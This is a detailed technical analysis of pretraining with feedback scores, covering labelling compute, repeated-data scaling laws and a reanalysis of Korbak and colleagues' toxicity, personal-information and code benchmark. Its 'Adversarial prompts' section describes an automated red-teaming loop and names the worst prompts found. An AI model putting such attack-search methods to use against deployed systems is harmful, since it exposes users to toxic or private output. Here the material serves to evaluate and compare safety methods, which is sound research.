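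labelling / training = ⅓ × (N_ann / N) × (T_ann / T)

Korbak and colleagues write in their conclusion that running the reward model, their term for the scorer, takes little compute compared to pretraining. They argue that the scorer can be much smaller than the language model and that techniques such as low-precision arithmetic can make it faster. In their own toxicity experiments, though, the classifier and the language model each had 124 million parameters, so by the formula, scoring the pool took a third as much compute as training on it.

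A more careful count gives a somewhat lower figure. About 39 million of each model's parameters belong to the table that turns tokens into numbers. The language model uses this table again to score every token in the vocabulary, but the classifier doesn't need that step. Counting only the 85 million parameters that do most of the classifier's computation puts labelling at about 23% of training compute, which is still not low. For the other two tasks, the formula is little help in estimating compute, because a pattern matcher with a small language tool found the personal information and an ordinary style checker found the faults in the code.

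The remark holds up much better for large models. With the same classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model, labelling costs 0.6% of training if the classifier reads as many tokens as the model does. But this changes if a strict filter needs a larger pool, as in design C:

| Keep fraction | Tokens scored per token kept | Labelling cost, 124M model | Labelling cost, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
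| 100% | 1 | 33% of training | 0.6% of training |
| 50% | 2 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 10 | 333% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 50 | 1,667% | 30% |

A keep fraction of 2% is realistic for some quality filters, since the strictest one Mohri and colleagues tested kept 2.1% of the tokens. A toxicity filter would rarely need to be that strict. In design B the pool is fixed, so labelling it takes the same compute however strict the filter is.

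The labelling model can also be large. *Safety Pretraining* describes using a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5-7B, to produce safety scores for pretraining data. If such a model scored every token once, scoring would again take a third as much compute as training a language model of the same size, and 2.3 times as much as training a one-billion-parameter model. Developers can reduce this compute by having the large model score a sample and training a small classifier on its scores. Rathi and Radford's token classifiers, which were also trained on automatically produced labels, took a small fraction of pretraining compute to run.

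The result can depend heavily on the values used in the formula. Cui and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, which has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token. The paper defines N_ann as the judge's size, which could mean either number. In one of their experiments, a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 106 billion tokens, and the judge labelled only the mathematics and code, about 16 billion tokens. Labelling takes about 2% as much compute as training if N_ann is the smaller number, and 21% if it is the larger. The smaller number is closer to the arithmetic that the judge performs. However, T_ann also includes the text that the judge generates, and this judge generates reasoning about each document before scoring it, so the true share is somewhat above 2%.

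In instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, scoring can easily take more compute than training. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses the same factors of 6 for training and 2 for scoring, and trains for two epochs. If a model the same size as the trained model scores the pool once, scoring and training take equal compute when the pool is six times as large as the selected set. Random selection requires no compute for scoring.

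*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) proposes a single limit of K operations for scoring the whole pool and training on the selected text combined. The paper is about fine-tuning, but the rule also works for the toxicity experiments. Let K be 2.47 × 10¹⁸, the number of operations in one ordinary run on 3.32 billion tokens. In design B, scoring the pool leaves 1.65 × 10¹⁸ operations, enough to train on 2.2 billion tokens, or one and a third passes over the kept text. In design C, a developer could at most score about 4.0 billion tokens and train once on the 2.0 billion that pass. With conditional training, the developer could label and train on about 2.4 billion tokens. Counting the operations used for scoring and labeling therefore reduces the training text each of these methods can process by between a quarter and two fifths.

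When a comparison is meant to guide a developer who will train one model, it is right to count the full labelling compute against each run that uses the labels. Doing so would be harsh in a benchmark where several runs share the labels. Korbak and colleagues needed one set of toxicity scores for all five objectives, and split across five runs, the labelling compute is about 7% of the training compute for each. Cui and colleagues nevertheless count the full amount against every run that uses the labels. The choice doesn't affect a comparison between filtering and conditional training from the same pool, because both methods need the same scores.

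### When equal tokens mean equal compute

If two models have the same architecture and see the same number of tokens, 6ND gives the same training compute for both. A token-matched comparison is then also compute-matched, which is why four rows of the first table have the same value, 2.47. Labelling is the largest exception, and control tokens are a smaller one.

If one control token precedes every 25-token sentence, labels take up one position in 26, or 3.8%. Leaving 1% of the sentences unlabelled, as Korbak and colleagues did, hardly changes this. Their documents contained 3.32 billion tokens. A model that reads all of them with labels processes about 3.45 billion positions, which takes 4% more compute. A model that stops at 3.32 billion positions reads only 3.19 billion tokens of text. Neither difference could explain a large gap between two methods, but researchers should report which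 one they accepted. The labels' share grows as segments get shorter. In code with ten tokens to a line, a label on every line would take up 9% of the positions.

Sequence length affects compute because the model compares each token with the earlier ones in its window, work that 6ND leaves out. In a model like Korbak and colleagues', with 12 layers, 768 numbers per token in each layer and a window of 1,024 tokens, these comparisons take 2 × 12 × 1,024 × 768, or about 19 million, operations per token in the forward pass. That adds about 8% to the 248 million operations that the parameters account for, and halving the window would save about 4%. Methods that cut their text into equally long windows all use the same amount of this extra compute. The amount differs only if, say, filtering leaves shorter documents and the researchers train on each one separately.

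Loss masking creates a different mismatch, in the number of tokens a model is trained to predict. In one experiment, Rathi and Radford filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and one version of their method masked the loss on those tokens. The model still processes every token, so tokens seen and training compute are almost the same as in ordinary training, but at the 50% setting it learns from only half as many predictions.

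### Training steps and tuning effort

Two models trained on the same tokens get different numbers of parameter updates if their batch sizes differ. On the toxicity task, the batch size was 64 sequences for ordinary training, conditional training, filtering and unlikelihood, and 1,024 for the two reward-weighted objectives, RWR and AWR. If every sequence has 1,024 tokens, training on 3.32 billion tokens takes about 50,700 updates with the smaller batch and 3,170 with the larger one.

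In the toxicity runs, the reward-weighted methods, AWR and RWR, used larger batches and so made a sixteenth as many updates, which may have hurt them. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned their toxicity and personal-information models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. After the toxicity runs, ordinary training averaged 72.1, AWR 66.0 and RWR 58.2. In the personal-information runs, where all objectives used batches of 64, the scores were 72.1, 72.7 and 70.1. The large deficits therefore appear only in the runs with fewer updates, but the β settings also differed between the two tasks, so the deficits can't be attributed to batch size alone. The researchers had chosen the large batch for its low training loss. Using the same batch size for every method would equalise the number of updates, but might suit some methods badly.

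Tuning effort is harder to match. Korbak and colleagues tried the same learning rates and batch sizes for every objective. Ordinary training has no other settings, but filtering and conditional training each have a threshold, unlikelihood has a threshold and a weight, and AWR has α and β. They repeated the search over learning rates and batch sizes for each combination of these extra settings, so methods with more settings got more attempts. Each attempt can take as much compute as a full run.

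Trying more settings improves the best result even when the settings make no real difference. If nine equally good versions of a method differ only by chance, the best will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical run. With three versions, the gain is about 0.85. Korbak and colleagues chose settings by misalignment score and general ability, the same measures they reported as their main results, so the published scores may include some of this luck. It is unlikely to explain a tenfold drop in toxicity, but it could easily change the ranking of two methods with similar scores.

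A simple remedy is to give every method the same number of attempts, then retrain the winning version with a new random seed and report only that run. Cui and colleagues took a similar precaution when testing their models. They tried several quality labels in front of each test question and kept the best, so they did the same for the ordinary model, with no label as an extra option.

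## What a repeated token is worth

When a filter deletes text and the token budget stays the same, the model has to go through the remaining text more often:

epochs = budget ÷ (pool × keep fraction)

The 2023 benchmark's pool was no larger than its budget, so training on filtered data meant repeating some of it to fill the budget. A larger pool reduces this repetition. In one experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues had a budget of 84 billion tokens and a pool of 178 billion. Their filter kept the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia could predict best. This left 44 billion tokens, so the full budget amounted to just under two epochs.

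Training for ten epochs on the same text often produces a better model than training for one epoch, but a worse model than a single pass over ten times as much fresh text.

### The effective-data formula

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. To describe the results, they assumed that each pass over the same text is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the pass before. U unique tokens, repeated R times after the first pass, are then worth as much as

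D' = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R · U

fresh tokens. Ten epochs mean R = 9, unlike in C = 6NRU, where R counts every epoch. A smooth curve approximates the sum:

D' = U + U·R*·(1 − exp(−R/R*))

D', the effective data, replaces D in the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. The constant R* equals (1 − δ)/δ. A fit to 182 of the runs gave R* = 15.387756, which makes the second epoch worth about 94% as much as fresh text. Over 16 epochs, repeated tokens are worth about 63% as much as fresh ones on average. However long training continues, D' can't exceed U·(1 + R*), or about 16.4 times the number of unique tokens.

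For a pool and a budget of 3.32 billion tokens each, the formula gives these values:

| Keep fraction | Unique tokens | Epochs | Effective data | Average worth of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.66B | 2 | 3.27B | 97% |
| 25% | 0.83B | 4 | 3.09B | 91% |
| 10% | 0.33B | 10 | 2.59B | 76% |
| 2% | 0.066B | 50 | 1.05B | 30% |

A filter that keeps half of the text therefore loses very little to repetition. A filter that keeps 2% loses more than two thirds of the budget's value, and further training would hardly help, because the text it keeps can't be worth more than 1.09 billion fresh tokens, however often it is repeated.

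The loss changes less steeply than the effective data, because the formula raises D' to the power 0.353. With the fitted constants, the data term of the loss is 0.65 for 3.32 billion fresh tokens. It rises by 0.004 at a keep fraction of 50%, by 0.06 at 10% and by 0.33 at 2%.

### Where the four-epoch rule comes from

Many researchers take from this work the rule that about four epochs are harmless, which is based on comparisons at equal compute. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with 0.5% higher loss than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues also tested models with 4.2 billion parameters on 19 language tasks, and scores did not drop significantly until after about four epochs. In the formula, the value of a repeat declines smoothly, with no threshold at four epochs.

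The 8.7-billion-parameter model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, so with four epochs it had about five unique tokens per parameter. The experiment does not show that four epochs are harmless for a model with far less unique text per parameter. The 124-million-parameter model in the table has 2.7 unique tokens per parameter at a keep fraction of 10%, and about 0.5 at 2%.

The estimate of 15.4 for R* is also less certain than reporting it to six decimal places implies. The full law discounts excess parameters as well as repeated tokens, on the theory that a model can be too large for its data. When Muennighoff and colleagues discounted only repeated tokens, R* was 2.9 and the fit was slightly worse.

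Lovelace and colleagues later traced part of the problem to the law's other constants, which came from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. With those constants, the law explained only 71% of the variation among the 2023 study's single-epoch runs, which repeat no data. Refitting the constants to those runs raised this to 99% and almost eliminated the discount on parameters. In a slightly different selection of the 2023 runs, with refitted constants and a discount only on repeated tokens, R* was 23.8. At a keep fraction of 10%, the effective data would be 1.3 billion tokens with R* = 2.9 and 2.8 billion with R* = 23.8.

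### When more epochs make the model worse

In the effective-data formula, the value of a repeated token can fall to zero but not below it. Real models can overfit, getting worse on new text while still improving on their training text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs, such as those with 44 epochs, where the law predicted a much lower loss than the models reached. They excluded the runs they could identify as overfitted when they estimated R*.

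Lovelace and colleagues built a law that includes the harm. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. First they fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the single-epoch runs. Then they used it to predict the longer runs as if every token had been new, and treated the gap between prediction and result as the cost of repetition. The simplest version of their law is

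L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The term with B counts a repeated token the same as a new one, and the last term adds a penalty for repetition. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, because a large model can memorise a small dataset more easily. P was 0.023 with ordinary training settings. A more flexible version of the law fits better. Its penalty grows roughly as R to the power 1.7, so each additional epoch adds more to the penalty than the one before.

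The simple penalty explained 95% of the variation among the multi-epoch runs. The effective-data formula, refitted to the same runs, explained 58% and gave an R* of 7.75. Using that value of R* would lower the effective data in the table to 2.10 billion tokens at a keep fraction of 10% and to 0.58 billion at 2%.

Chai and Xiong measured the cost more directly. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each with a model of the same size that had seen the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss closely followed

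ΔL = 0.0203 · z^1.07, with z = R·N/U

in which N includes the embedding parameters and ΔL is in bits per byte of text. The variable z is the same combination that appears in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. Of the repeated runs that had a matching one-epoch run on the same amount of unique text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than that run. No effective-data formula can describe such a result, since D' is never smaller than U.

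The next table applies all three formulas to the 124-million-parameter model. It shows the predicted increase in loss compared with a run on 3.32 billion fresh tokens. For the effective-data formula, it counts only the data term. The last column assumes about four bytes per token to convert Chai and Xiong's unit.

| Keep fraction | Epochs | Effective data, R* = 15.4 | Lovelace and colleagues | Chai and Xiong |
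|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The formulas all predict that two epochs do almost no harm here and that four do little. At ten epochs, their predictions differ by more than a factor of three. Weight decay limits overfitting, and Chai and Xiong trained without it, which probably explains part of the difference. For the 2% filter, which means 50 epochs, both newer formulas would predict very large increases, but those predictions are not very reliable because the runs used to fit the formulas stopped at 16 epochs.

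Chai and Xiong also estimated that the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one after 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where N excludes embedding parameters. For 3.32 billion tokens and the model's 85 million non-embedding parameters, this is about six and a half epochs, or a keep fraction of about 15%. The formula with R* = 15.4 puts the same point at about 25 epochs. By the newer estimate, the four-epoch rule still roughly holds for a model of this size with a mild filter, but much heavier repetition looks considerably worse than it did under the older formula.

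### Model size, data size and the kind of text

When the amount of unique data is fixed, the best number of epochs depends on model size. Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same billion unique tokens, with a separate run for each number of epochs. Loss was lowest at about 15 epochs for the 127-million-parameter model and at about 4 for the 2-billion-parameter model. For the three smallest models, loss had not clearly started to rise even at 64 epochs. When Chai and Xiong instead gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs for web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 across a fiftyfold range of model sizes.

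They report that loss in the runs on a billion tokens is lowest near 4.5 · (U/N)^0.51 epochs. For the benchmark-sized model, this suggests about nine epochs at a keep fraction of 10%, so a run of ten would be close to the best possible with this text. At 2% it suggests four epochs. Using the whole budget would then mean training for 46 epochs too many, so matching tokens seen would make the filter look worse than it would be for a developer who stopped at a sensible point.

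*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that larger datasets tolerate more repetition in linear regression, a much simpler problem than pretraining, where such results can be proved. The paper studies how many times larger a dataset must be for one pass to do as well as K passes over the original. For small K, this factor is about K, so repeated data is nearly as good as new data. As K increases, the factor levels off. In one standard setting, its limit is proportional to the logarithm of the original dataset's size, whereas the effective-data formula sets the limit at 16.4 for every dataset.

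In that setting, going from one million examples to fifty million would raise the ceiling by only about 28%. For data in which a few patterns are common and most are rare, the ceiling rises faster, as a power of dataset size. Yan and colleagues ran language-model experiments with up to 200 billion repeated tokens and found that the point where repetition stopped helping rose with the logarithm of dataset size. However, the proof for the standard setting assumes a constant learning rate. With the decaying rates normally used to train language models, the ceiling has an upper limit that does not grow with the dataset, so the theory supports the experiments less firmly than it first seems to.

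Repetition does more harm with some kinds of text than with others. At 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong found that 12 epochs of web text gave a lower loss than one epoch at every model size, but 12 epochs of GitHub code gave a higher loss than one. In general, repetition did more harm when the text had a less varied vocabulary. The same filter strength could therefore do more damage in the benchmark's Python task than in its toxicity task. For mathematics, *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites the developers of SmolLM2, a small open model, who saw gains level off after about ten epochs.

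Repeating only the best text can also hurt performance. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 850 million parameters on different mixtures of good and mediocre web text. The best 5% of the documents appeared about 16 times in one mixture and about 10 times in the other. The models did about equally well early in training, but the one with more repetition improved more slowly later and finished worse. Its mixture contained more high-quality text, so document quality is unlikely to explain the worse result.

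The order of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong found that showing the model each portion of the data several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with making full passes. This is much larger than the increase from ten ordinary epochs in the table. A filtered run should therefore go through everything the filter kept before repeating any of it.

### Stronger weight decay

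Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its data. It is usually set to 0.1. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the best setting when compute is unlimited but there are only 200 million unique tokens. At 0.1, too many epochs made a 300-million-parameter model worse. A 1.4-billion-parameter model also did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even with the learning rate and number of epochs tuned for each.

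They then tuned weight decay together with the other settings:

| Parameters | 150M | 300M | 600M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Best number of epochs | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

With these settings, larger models were always better. The best runs used two to four times as many epochs as the four-epoch rule allows. This doesn't strictly contradict the rule, because Kim and colleagues were looking for the lowest loss they could reach with 200 million tokens, and repeated text can lower the loss even if it helps less than fresh text would. They do reject the effective-data formula's assumption that loss never rises with more epochs.

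Lovelace and colleagues confirmed the benefit of weight decay in their own runs. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. When they fitted the effective-data formula to the runs with strong weight decay, R* rose from 7.75 to 13.97, close to the 2023 value. Differences in training settings may therefore explain some of the disagreement about R*.

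Strong weight decay makes the model worse when no text is repeated. For a 124-million-parameter model that sees 3.32 billion tokens, Lovelace and colleagues' fitted constants imply that it raises loss by about 0.14. At ten epochs, its benefit would offset only about 0.05 of that increase, so the ordinary setting would still be better. The two settings would give equal loss at about 16 epochs, or a keep fraction of 6%. Researchers who test a very strict filter should therefore tune weight decay for it separately, since a setting chosen for one pass over the whole pool would put the filtered model at an unnecessary disadvantage.

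### Repeating what the filter missed

All of these laws predict loss on held-out text, not how often a model will insult someone or reveal a phone number. Repetition could make a filtered model less fluent without making it ruder, so a drop in effective data from 3.3 to 2.6 billion tokens can't be converted into a change in misalignment score.

Repetition also affects the undesirable text that the filter misses. If a share r of the kept tokens is undesirable, the model trains on r × budget undesirable tokens, however strict the filter is. Of these, r × unique tokens are distinct, and each appears once per epoch. If r is 0.1% and the budget is 3.32 billion tokens, the model trains on 3.32 million undesirable tokens. With a keep fraction of 50%, these are 1.66 million distinct tokens seen twice. With 10%, they are 332,000 seen ten times, and with 2%, about 66,000 seen fifty times.

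A stricter filter normally has a lower r, so the total should fall, but a passage that passes both filters gets more exposure under the stricter one. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a related trade-off in a filter for dangerous biological knowledge. It compares deleting every document that contains at least two blocked terms with sending those documents to a classifier for review. The review saves more harmless documents but lets more dangerous ones through. At a fixed budget and with a limited pool, the version without review would include fewer distinct misses but repeat each one more often.

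The number of distinct toxic examples a filter misses may not matter much, since a model can learn to be rude from many different examples without memorising any of them. But with personal information, the harm lies in the exact string. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 phone numbers, each appearing once, and a filter misses 1% of them while keeping 10% of the text. Ordinary training shows the model all 10,000 numbers once. A filtered run of the same length shows it 100 numbers ten times each. Total exposure falls by 90% and 9,900 people are safe, but the other 100 may be worse off than with no filter. Conditional training would show the model all 10,000 numbers once, mostly labelled "bad", spreading a smaller risk over many more people.

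The benchmark's score for personal information would not reveal this problem because it counts anything in the model's samples that looks like personal information, including invented phone numbers. A better test would prompt the model with the text that came before a real phone number in training and check whether it completes the number correctly.

A literature search found no experiment that repeats a filtered corpus and then tests whether the model has memorised what the filter missed. The closest evidence comes from studies of repeated text in general. *FictionalQA* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents mixed with ordinary web text. Before fine-tuning, the models could reproduce almost none of the documents' last 50 tokens, and afterwards they still could not do so for documents held back from training. For the training documents, exact recall rose over repeated epochs until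 the strongest models had memorised all the endings. The number of epochs this took may not apply to pretraining.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports pretraining models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on a corpus that included a set of repeated short stories. Repetition made the models better at predicting new stories of the same kind, but they predicted the repeated stories better than the new ones, a sign that they had partly memorised them. A falling held-out loss is therefore not evidence against memorisation of the training text.

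The method in *Hubble* (2025) could fill the gap. *Hubble* inserted test passages between ordinary documents in a corpus of over 500 billion tokens, so there was no doubt about what the model had seen. Someone testing a filter could add invented phone numbers to the pool before filtering, train models for different numbers of epochs at the same token budget, and check which of the phone numbers that passed the filter each model can recite.

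## The 2023 benchmark at 3.3 billion tokens

The filtered models in Korbak and colleagues' benchmark trained on their text for about two or four epochs, and the scaling laws predict little harm from that much repetition. Filtering still made results much worse on some of the benchmark's measures, and repetition is unlikely to explain most of that harm.

### Eighteen models and three tasks

Korbak and colleagues trained six models for each of three tasks: one with ordinary training (MLE) and five with objectives that use scores. All the models use the GPT-2 small architecture, which has 124 million parameters. The toxicity and personal-information tasks used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, and the code task used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub. Each task's dataset contained 3.32 billion tokens.

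The detector for personal information counts phone numbers, email addresses, web addresses, dates of birth, and names of people, places and organisations. The code task penalises violations of PEP8, the style guide for Python. PEP8 covers things like spacing and line length, so a program can violate it and still work correctly.

To measure alignment, the researchers generated 4,096 unprompted samples of 10 to 128 tokens from each model. They sharpened the model's probabilities somewhat, then drew each token from the most probable ones that together made up 90% of the probability. This favours typical text, so rare insults should appear less often than in unrestricted samples.

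The scorer that rated these samples had also labelled the training text. A model that learned the scorer's errors would therefore get a better misalignment score without behaving better. All five objectives other than MLE used these labels, so using the same scorer for labelling and evaluation probably distorts comparisons with MLE more than comparisons among the five.

### Misalignment scores

Conditional training scored lowest on toxicity and personal information, with filtering second on both. Its toxicity score was 0.0011, about one-thirteenth of the MLE model's 0.0141. Its personal information score was 0.0013, or about one detected item per 770 characters. Filtering scored lowest on code. Unlikelihood reduced toxicity considerably but barely helped on the other two tasks, and the reward-weighted methods, RWR and AWR, improved only slightly on MLE.

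A thirteenfold gap is too large to be chance, but the order of the two best methods on toxicity is less certain. An average score of 0.0011 over 4,096 samples adds up to 4.5, and some of that total comes from harmless text, which never scores exactly zero. In a LessWrong reply under their summary of the paper, Korbak and colleagues said that they labelled only about the safest 5% of sentences "good". For toxicity, the cutoff was 0.00056. If a typical harmless sample scores 0.0006, harmless text accounts for about 2.5 of the 4.5, and the remainder is equivalent to two samples with the maximum toxicity score of 1. Four such samples would raise the average to about 0.0016, so a small difference between two good methods could easily be chance.

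Conditional training also reduced the highest toxicity scores most in a larger set of 10,240 samples, which gives the ranking some support. However, Korbak and colleagues report no repeated pretraining runs with different random seeds, and more samples from the same model can't show how much the result would vary between runs.

### Distance from GPT-3

Their main measure of general ability is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They drew N = 4,096 samples from GPT-3, each at most 64 tokens long, and estimated

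KL ≈ (1/N) · Σₙ log(p_GPT3(xₙ) / π(xₙ))

Here xₙ is a sample, and p_GPT3(xₙ) and π(xₙ) are the probabilities that GPT-3 and the small model assign to it. For code, a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, replaced GPT-3. Every small model was evaluated on the same samples, so GPT-3's part of the formula is the same for all of them, and two models differ in KL only by how well they predict GPT-3's text.

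Measuring KL from GPT-3 favours MLE, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3 was itself trained with MLE, so its samples contain names, web addresses and occasional insults. A model that has learned to avoid these will predict the samples worse. Filtering raised KL more than any other method on personal information and on code, but did not raise it significantly on toxicity.

The bias could easily be larger than the effect of repetition. Suppose the average GPT-3 sample contains one name of a person, place or organisation, and the filtered model gives that name a twentieth of the probability the MLE model does. This would add log 20, or about 3.0, to the filtered model's KL. The formulas in the previous section predict that four epochs would increase loss by 0.010 to 0.024 per token, which would add only 0.6 to 1.5 over a full 64-token sample. Two epochs would add at most about 0.3.

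Conditional training was at a similar disadvantage, because the researchers put "good" in front of GPT-3's text before measuring the KL. On code, they put it before every line, and conditional training still had a smaller penalty than filtering. The comparison is less even on personal information, where they put a single "good" at the start of the sample. That label applies only to the first sentence, so the conditional model could assign more probability to names in later sentences. The filtered model's training text contained few names.

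Conditional training and MLE were the only objectives on the Pareto frontier of KL and misalignment in all three tasks, meaning that no other objective beat them on one measure without doing worse on the other. Because KL is biased, the frontier is weaker evidence about general ability than it seems.

### Other tests of ability

GLUE avoids this problem because it doesn't ask models to generate or predict GPT-3's text. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned each toxicity and personal-information model on eight of its language-understanding tasks. They also trained a model with random initial parameters directly on these tasks, with no pretraining, and it averaged 53.4. MLE averaged 72.1, so its pretraining was worth 18.7 points. The table shows how much of that gain each objective preserved:

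| Objective | GLUE, toxicity models | Gain preserved | GLUE, personal-information models | Gain preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 72.1 | 100% | 72.1 | 100% |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 96% | 72.5 | 102% |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 94% | 71.4 | 96% |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 82% | 72.9 | 104% |
| AWR | 66.0 | 67% | 72.7 | 103% |
| RWR | 58.2 | 26% | 70.1 | 89% |

Filtering scored 1.1 points below MLE on GLUE for toxicity and 0.7 below for personal information. Nearly half of the toxicity loss came from one of GLUE's eight tasks, CoLA, in which the model judges whether sentences are grammatical. CoLA is also noisy, as MLE's scores on it had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across three fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model. The researchers also chose the fine-tuning settings using the MLE toxicity model and reused them for the others, which may have given MLE a slight advantage.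 These results show no severe loss from filtering, although the researchers warn in their introduction that filtering out all undesirable content "severely handicaps" a model's capabilities.

The evidence against filtering is somewhat stronger on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Filtering reduced accuracy there, while conditional training did slightly better than MLE on both Pile tasks. Names may matter here too, because the last word of a story passage is often a character's name. That would explain a loss on the personal information task better than one on the toxicity task.

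For code, the researchers used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with tests for checking the solutions. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 10 attempts passed, then repeated this with 100 attempts. With 100 attempts, filtering was the only one of the five methods to match MLE. Conditional training did no better than RWR or AWR, and unlikelihood came last.

Filtering had the worst KL on code but the best HumanEval result of the five methods. The most likely reason is that Codex often writes code that violates PEP8, and a model trained on code with few violations predicts such code badly even if it can program well. At least for code, its worse KL is poor evidence that filtering made the model less capable.

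Conditional training, and to a lesser extent filtering, also made the vocabulary of the samples less varied. This makes sense for conditional training if "good" covers only 5% of sentences. Classifier scores of 0.0005 and 0.0007 reflect almost no difference in rudeness, so the label may also select for subject or style. Neither method reduced the samples to a few repeated phrases.

### Adversarial prompts

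Unprompted samples show what a model writes by default, so to test how it behaves when provoked, Korbak and colleagues used automated red-teaming to search for prompts that cause bad behaviour. They started with a set of prompts, generated 512 responses to each, and scored them. They then drew four prompts, favouring those with the worst responses, and gave them as examples to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which wrote 20 more. They repeated this for ten rounds and ran the whole procedure ten times for each model.

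Conditional training and filtering were generally the most robust. On toxicity and personal information, conditional training still had scores up to ten times lower than MLE's after ten rounds. Unlikelihood had the most uneven results, as it was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information, where it was no better than MLE.

Unlikelihood's toxicity result is probably real, since the model also did unusually well on a fixed set of challenging prompts. The result fits the objective, which pushes the model away from the usual next words in text that is already offensive, as adversarial prompts often are. But the model was also very bad at LAMBADA, so it may be robust partly because it is bad at continuing any text. The worst prompt the search found for it was the letter "B", which led to an average toxicity of 0.008, compared with 0.96 for the MLE model's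 worst prompt and 0.16 for the conditional model's.

The averages can hide individual weaknesses. On personal information, the worst prompt for the conditional model was a list of five email addresses, which led to responses scoring 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the MLE model's worst prompt. An attacker needs only one good prompt, so the conditional model was more vulnerable on this measure. The researchers had tuned the search to be as effective as possible against the MLE model, so a search tuned against another model might have found worse prompts for that model.

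Scores for every objective were still rising after the tenth round, so these rankings don't show how the models would perform against a more persistent attacker.

### How much text the filters kept

The paper gives the filters' thresholds but not the percentiles behind them, and Korbak and colleagues have described the percentiles inconsistently elsewhere. In the LessWrong discussion, they said that the filter kept the best-scoring 25%, "so we effectively trained for 4 epochs". Their code documentation lists the filtered models for all three tasks under the name "Filtering median", which suggests that the filters kept half of the documents. *curious-filtering*, the description of a run that continued training the filtered code model, gives a threshold of 0.002361 but no percentile.

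| Keep fraction | Unique tokens | Epochs | Source of the keep fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.83B | 4 | Reply on LessWrong |
| 50% | 1.66B | 2 | Model name in the code's documentation |

The explicit reply is probably better evidence than a model name, which could be left over from an earlier experiment. But it's unclear which task the reply refers to, and the filters may not all have kept the same share. The epochs in the table are also based on the assumption that the kept documents are of average length. A simple count could settle the question for toxicity, because the released data includes each document's average score, according to *Dataset Card for pile-pii-scrubadub*.

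The personal-information filter deleted documents with more than 0.000286 items of personal information per character, averaged over their sentences. In a document of 70 sentences with 100 characters each, close to the average length in the pool, each name adds 0.000143 to that average, so the document can contain two names but not three. Almost any news report or biography of that length would be deleted, while mathematics and program code would often pass. The filter must therefore have changed the mix of genres considerably, as well as removing private details.

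The filter deleted code files whose violations per character, averaged over lines, exceeded 0.00236. This makes it much stricter about violations on short lines. One spacing violation on a five-character line counts as 0.2, so a 100-line file can have one such line but is deleted if it has two. An overlong line of 90 characters counts as only 0.011, so the same file could have 21 of those and be kept.

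### Pool, tokens and updates

All six models for a task started from the same pool and had the same token budget, so the benchmark is pool-matched and token-matched. It is not unique-token-matched, because filtering left only a quarter or a half of the unique tokens that MLE trained on.

The two tasks that used the Pile could have used more text. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues) describes a corpus of 825 GiB. At about four bytes per token, the benchmark's 3.32 billion tokens are roughly 1.5% of it. All 1.95 million documents came from a single numbered chunk of the Pile, according to the file names listed with the personal-information filter (*cocky_carson*, uploaded by tomekkorbak). A filter that keeps a quarter of the text would have needed 13.3 billion tokens, about 6% of the Pile, to fill the budget without repetition.

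Using more text would have taken more compute, however. Scoring the extra 10 billion tokens for toxicity takes about 2.47 × 10¹⁸ operations, as much as training another model. A keep fraction of one half would have reduced this to a third. Repeating text was reasonable for a benchmark of objectives, but the results therefore apply to a developer who has run out of text, although the researchers still had more available.

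Readers can check the budget using the released files. In *curious-filtering*, 12,588 updates of 128 sequences each cover 1.65 billion tokens, or 1,024 tokens per sequence. The last saved version of the filtered code model, *mighty-filtering* (uploaded by kejian), comes after 50,354 updates of 64 sequences each. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, that is 3.30 billion tokens, so this model received the full budget.

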